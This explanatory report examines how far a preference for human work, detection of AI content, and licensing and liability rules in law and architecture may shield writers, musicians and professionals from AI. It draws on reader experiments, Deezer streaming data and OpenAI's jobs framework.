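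Abel and Johnson also point out that their readers had already started the story and made their offers in private. Someone choosing a book may never start one with an AI's name on the cover. People also sometimes pay more for human work partly so that others will see them do it, which an experiment with only a few cents at stake can't test.

Book sales don't settle whether people will still want human work. Tuhin Chakrabarty's study of more than 14,000 self-published titles found that those with signs of AI generation sold less, according to Holloway in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*. But most buyers wouldn't have known which books those were. The books may have been worse, or their authors may have promoted them less.

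A lower price could easily outweigh a penalty of this size. A publisher that can get a text for a small fraction of a writer's fee can accept a 6% drop in its readers' approval. So a preference for human work will protect writers mainly where buyers refuse AI work altogether.

### Ninety thousand songs a day

The best figures on a market full of AI work come from music. In October 2026, the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, which usually means that bots played the tracks to collect royalties. Across Deezer's whole catalogue, 8% of streams were fraudulent. If the 85% figure still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks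 accounts for less than 0.5% of all streams.

Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so their low share is not clear evidence that listeners reject AI music. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the low share to this policy. If the uploaders' aim was fraud, many of the tracks were also never meant for people to hear. A fair test would compare new AI tracks with equally promoted new tracks by unknown musicians.

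Listeners who object to AI music often can't avoid it. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 74% of streaming users in eight countries believed their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% had at least one such track in their libraries. If those newcomers are typical, at least 31% of users are wrong about their playlists.

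Deezer plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes AI music from search results. In the survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out such music. The switch will be free, so if far fewer than 41% turn it on, the preference is weaker than people say. If most of the people who said they wanted a filter use it, the preference is real, but that won't show whether they would pay to avoid AI music.

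The switch is possible because AI music leaves traces that software can detect. Deezer says its tool misses about two AI tracks in a thousand and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in ten thousand. AI prose is harder to detect, because models trained on a single author's books can write passages that detectors rarely catch. Readers mostly have to trust the publisher, and the Villanova results suggest that a seller gains by passing off AI fiction as human. A law requiring disclosure would help buyers who care, but only if someone could catch the sellers who break it.

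### Will the preference last?

Raj and colleagues collected their data between March 2023 and June 2024, when AI writing was still a novelty, and they leave open whether the penalty will persist, shrink or reverse. Abel and Johnson found no significant difference in the label's effect between people who were more and less familiar with AI, so the penalty may not shrink as people get used to AI.

Opinion about AI music hasn't softened either. In Deezer's survey, 84% of people had used AI at least a few times, up 12 points from 2025, but 67% thought it could reduce creativity in music, up 3 points. The share of Americans who called AI a valuable tool for making music fell 17 points to 37%. In Brazil the share was 61%, so attitudes depend on more than exposure. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits from worry about AI music, although the polling company Ipsos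 carried out the survey.

People also object to some uses of AI more than others. In the same survey, 54% found it unacceptable for a favourite artist to use AI to create a whole track with little human involvement, while 45% found it acceptable for the artist to use AI to produce, mix or master one. Fans who insist on a human singer may still accept AI doing the sound engineer's work.

There seems to be no published estimate of how many workers a preference for human work could support. Abel and Johnson compare human writing with handmade goods, which still sell at a premium even though factories have long made things that work just as well. As a rough illustration, if a third of readers bought only human-written novels and paid 50% more for them, human novelists would together keep about half of their present income. Even this could be optimistic, because in the experiment, the third or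 so of participants who said they valued human writing more offered nothing extra for it.

The preference for human work also helps only when the buyer cares who made it. Readers want to know about a novelist's life, but a shop that needs 200 product descriptions has no reason to care who writes them. The preference therefore does little for people who write to order, and demand on freelance marketplaces has fallen most clearly for that kind of work.

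### Somebody to answer for it

In law and architecture, a client who is happy with an AI's work may still need a person to approve it. American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to represent other people in court. A lawyer who signs a filing in federal court certifies that they have reasonably checked its factual and legal basis. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Clients can also sue a lawyer for negligence, and a regulator can take away the lawyer's licence.

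Architects work under similar rules. Each American state licenses them, and for most large buildings a licensed professional has to seal the drawings before the local authority will issue a permit. The rules usually exempt small houses. Architects may generally seal only drawings they prepared or closely supervised. In Britain, the law protects the title "architect" but doesn't reserve the design of buildings for people who hold it.

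A licence determines who may do the work, a signature shows who checked it, and liability determines who pays when it goes wrong. Liability alone doesn't require a human, since a client can sue a company as easily as a person. An AI developer could in principle accept responsibility for a floor plan and insure itself against mistakes. Whether it would do so at a price clients would pay depends on how often the plans are wrong and how expensive the errors are. A licensing requirement is a stronger obstacle, because a developer can't satisfy it by offering to pay for the damage.

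### Where OpenAI expects people to stay

OpenAI's economists tried to account for these barriers when they sorted American jobs by how AI might change them. According to *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a person can remain necessary because of regulation and accountability, as for judges, because the service depends on a relationship, as in teaching, or because the work is physical, as in plumbing. GPT-5.4 assigned the occupations to these categories.

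Court reporters rank among the five occupations most exposed to AI on some measures, but in most jurisdictions a person must still certify each transcript. Editors have no such protection, and Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* lists editing among the riskiest kinds of work in OpenAI's results. The categories leave out a general preference for dealing with people. Richmond gives the example of customer service, and the categories would presumably also leave out a reader's wish for a human novelist.

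The study also compares what AI could do with what people used ChatGPT for in the second half of 2025. Both columns show shares of working time.

| Group of jobs | Tasks that AI could help with | Tasks with matching ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 90.0% | 23.8% |
| Could grow | 72.4% | 22.7% |
| Would be reorganised, with people still necessary | 67.1% | 14.9% |
| Less change for now | 27.4% | 6.4% |

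In jobs that would be reorganised but still need people, AI is used for about 22% of what it could help with, compared with about 26% in high-risk jobs. The need for a person seems to reduce AI use in these jobs only slightly, if at all.

OpenAI can't see who sent the messages, so a tenant who asks ChatGPT about a lease may count towards legal work just as a lawyer does. Licensing rules restrict who may act for somebody else, but people can generally represent themselves or draft their own contracts. A profession can therefore lose its simpler work to people who use AI to do it themselves, without any change in the law.

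Even if the law requires human lawyers, their number will depend on whether demand for their work grows as fast as each lawyer's output, as with any bottleneck task. Richmond adds that the need for people may change as technology and social preferences change.

### Delay or prevention?

In the personal blog post *The 80% That Stays Human Until It Doesn't*, Li argues that OpenAI's barriers are much weaker than they look. Li thinks licensing rules give way once the economic pressure is high enough. Governments quickly made exceptions for remote medical care during the COVID pandemic, and Li says AI companies are already lobbying to redefine which medical and legal work requires a licensed person.

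The pandemic showed that rules can change within weeks, but it is a poor precedent for removing people from the work. The emergency exceptions mostly changed where doctors could practise and how they could see patients, and a licensed person still gave the care. The exceptions also helped doctors keep working. A rule that let an AI system practise alone would threaten their income, and their professional bodies could lobby against it.

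Li's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that OpenAI's categories protect a job's title but not its contents. A teacher or doctor may keep the post while AI takes over the lesson plans or the diagnosis. Similarly, a court reporter might certify 40 AI transcripts a day after reading a few pages of each, which would satisfy the rule requiring a signature but eliminate most of the human work behind it.

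How long a rule lasts probably depends on its purpose. The certificate on a transcript exists mainly to guarantee accuracy. If courts compared transcripts with recordings and found that AI made fewer errors than people, the case for the certificate would weaken. Other rules concern authority. National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* argues that the legal system is unlikely to let a language model issue criminal sentences, even if AI could one day do a federal judge's work. A test of accuracy would not settle whether to allow it, because people disagree about the right sentence and about who should have the power to impose it.
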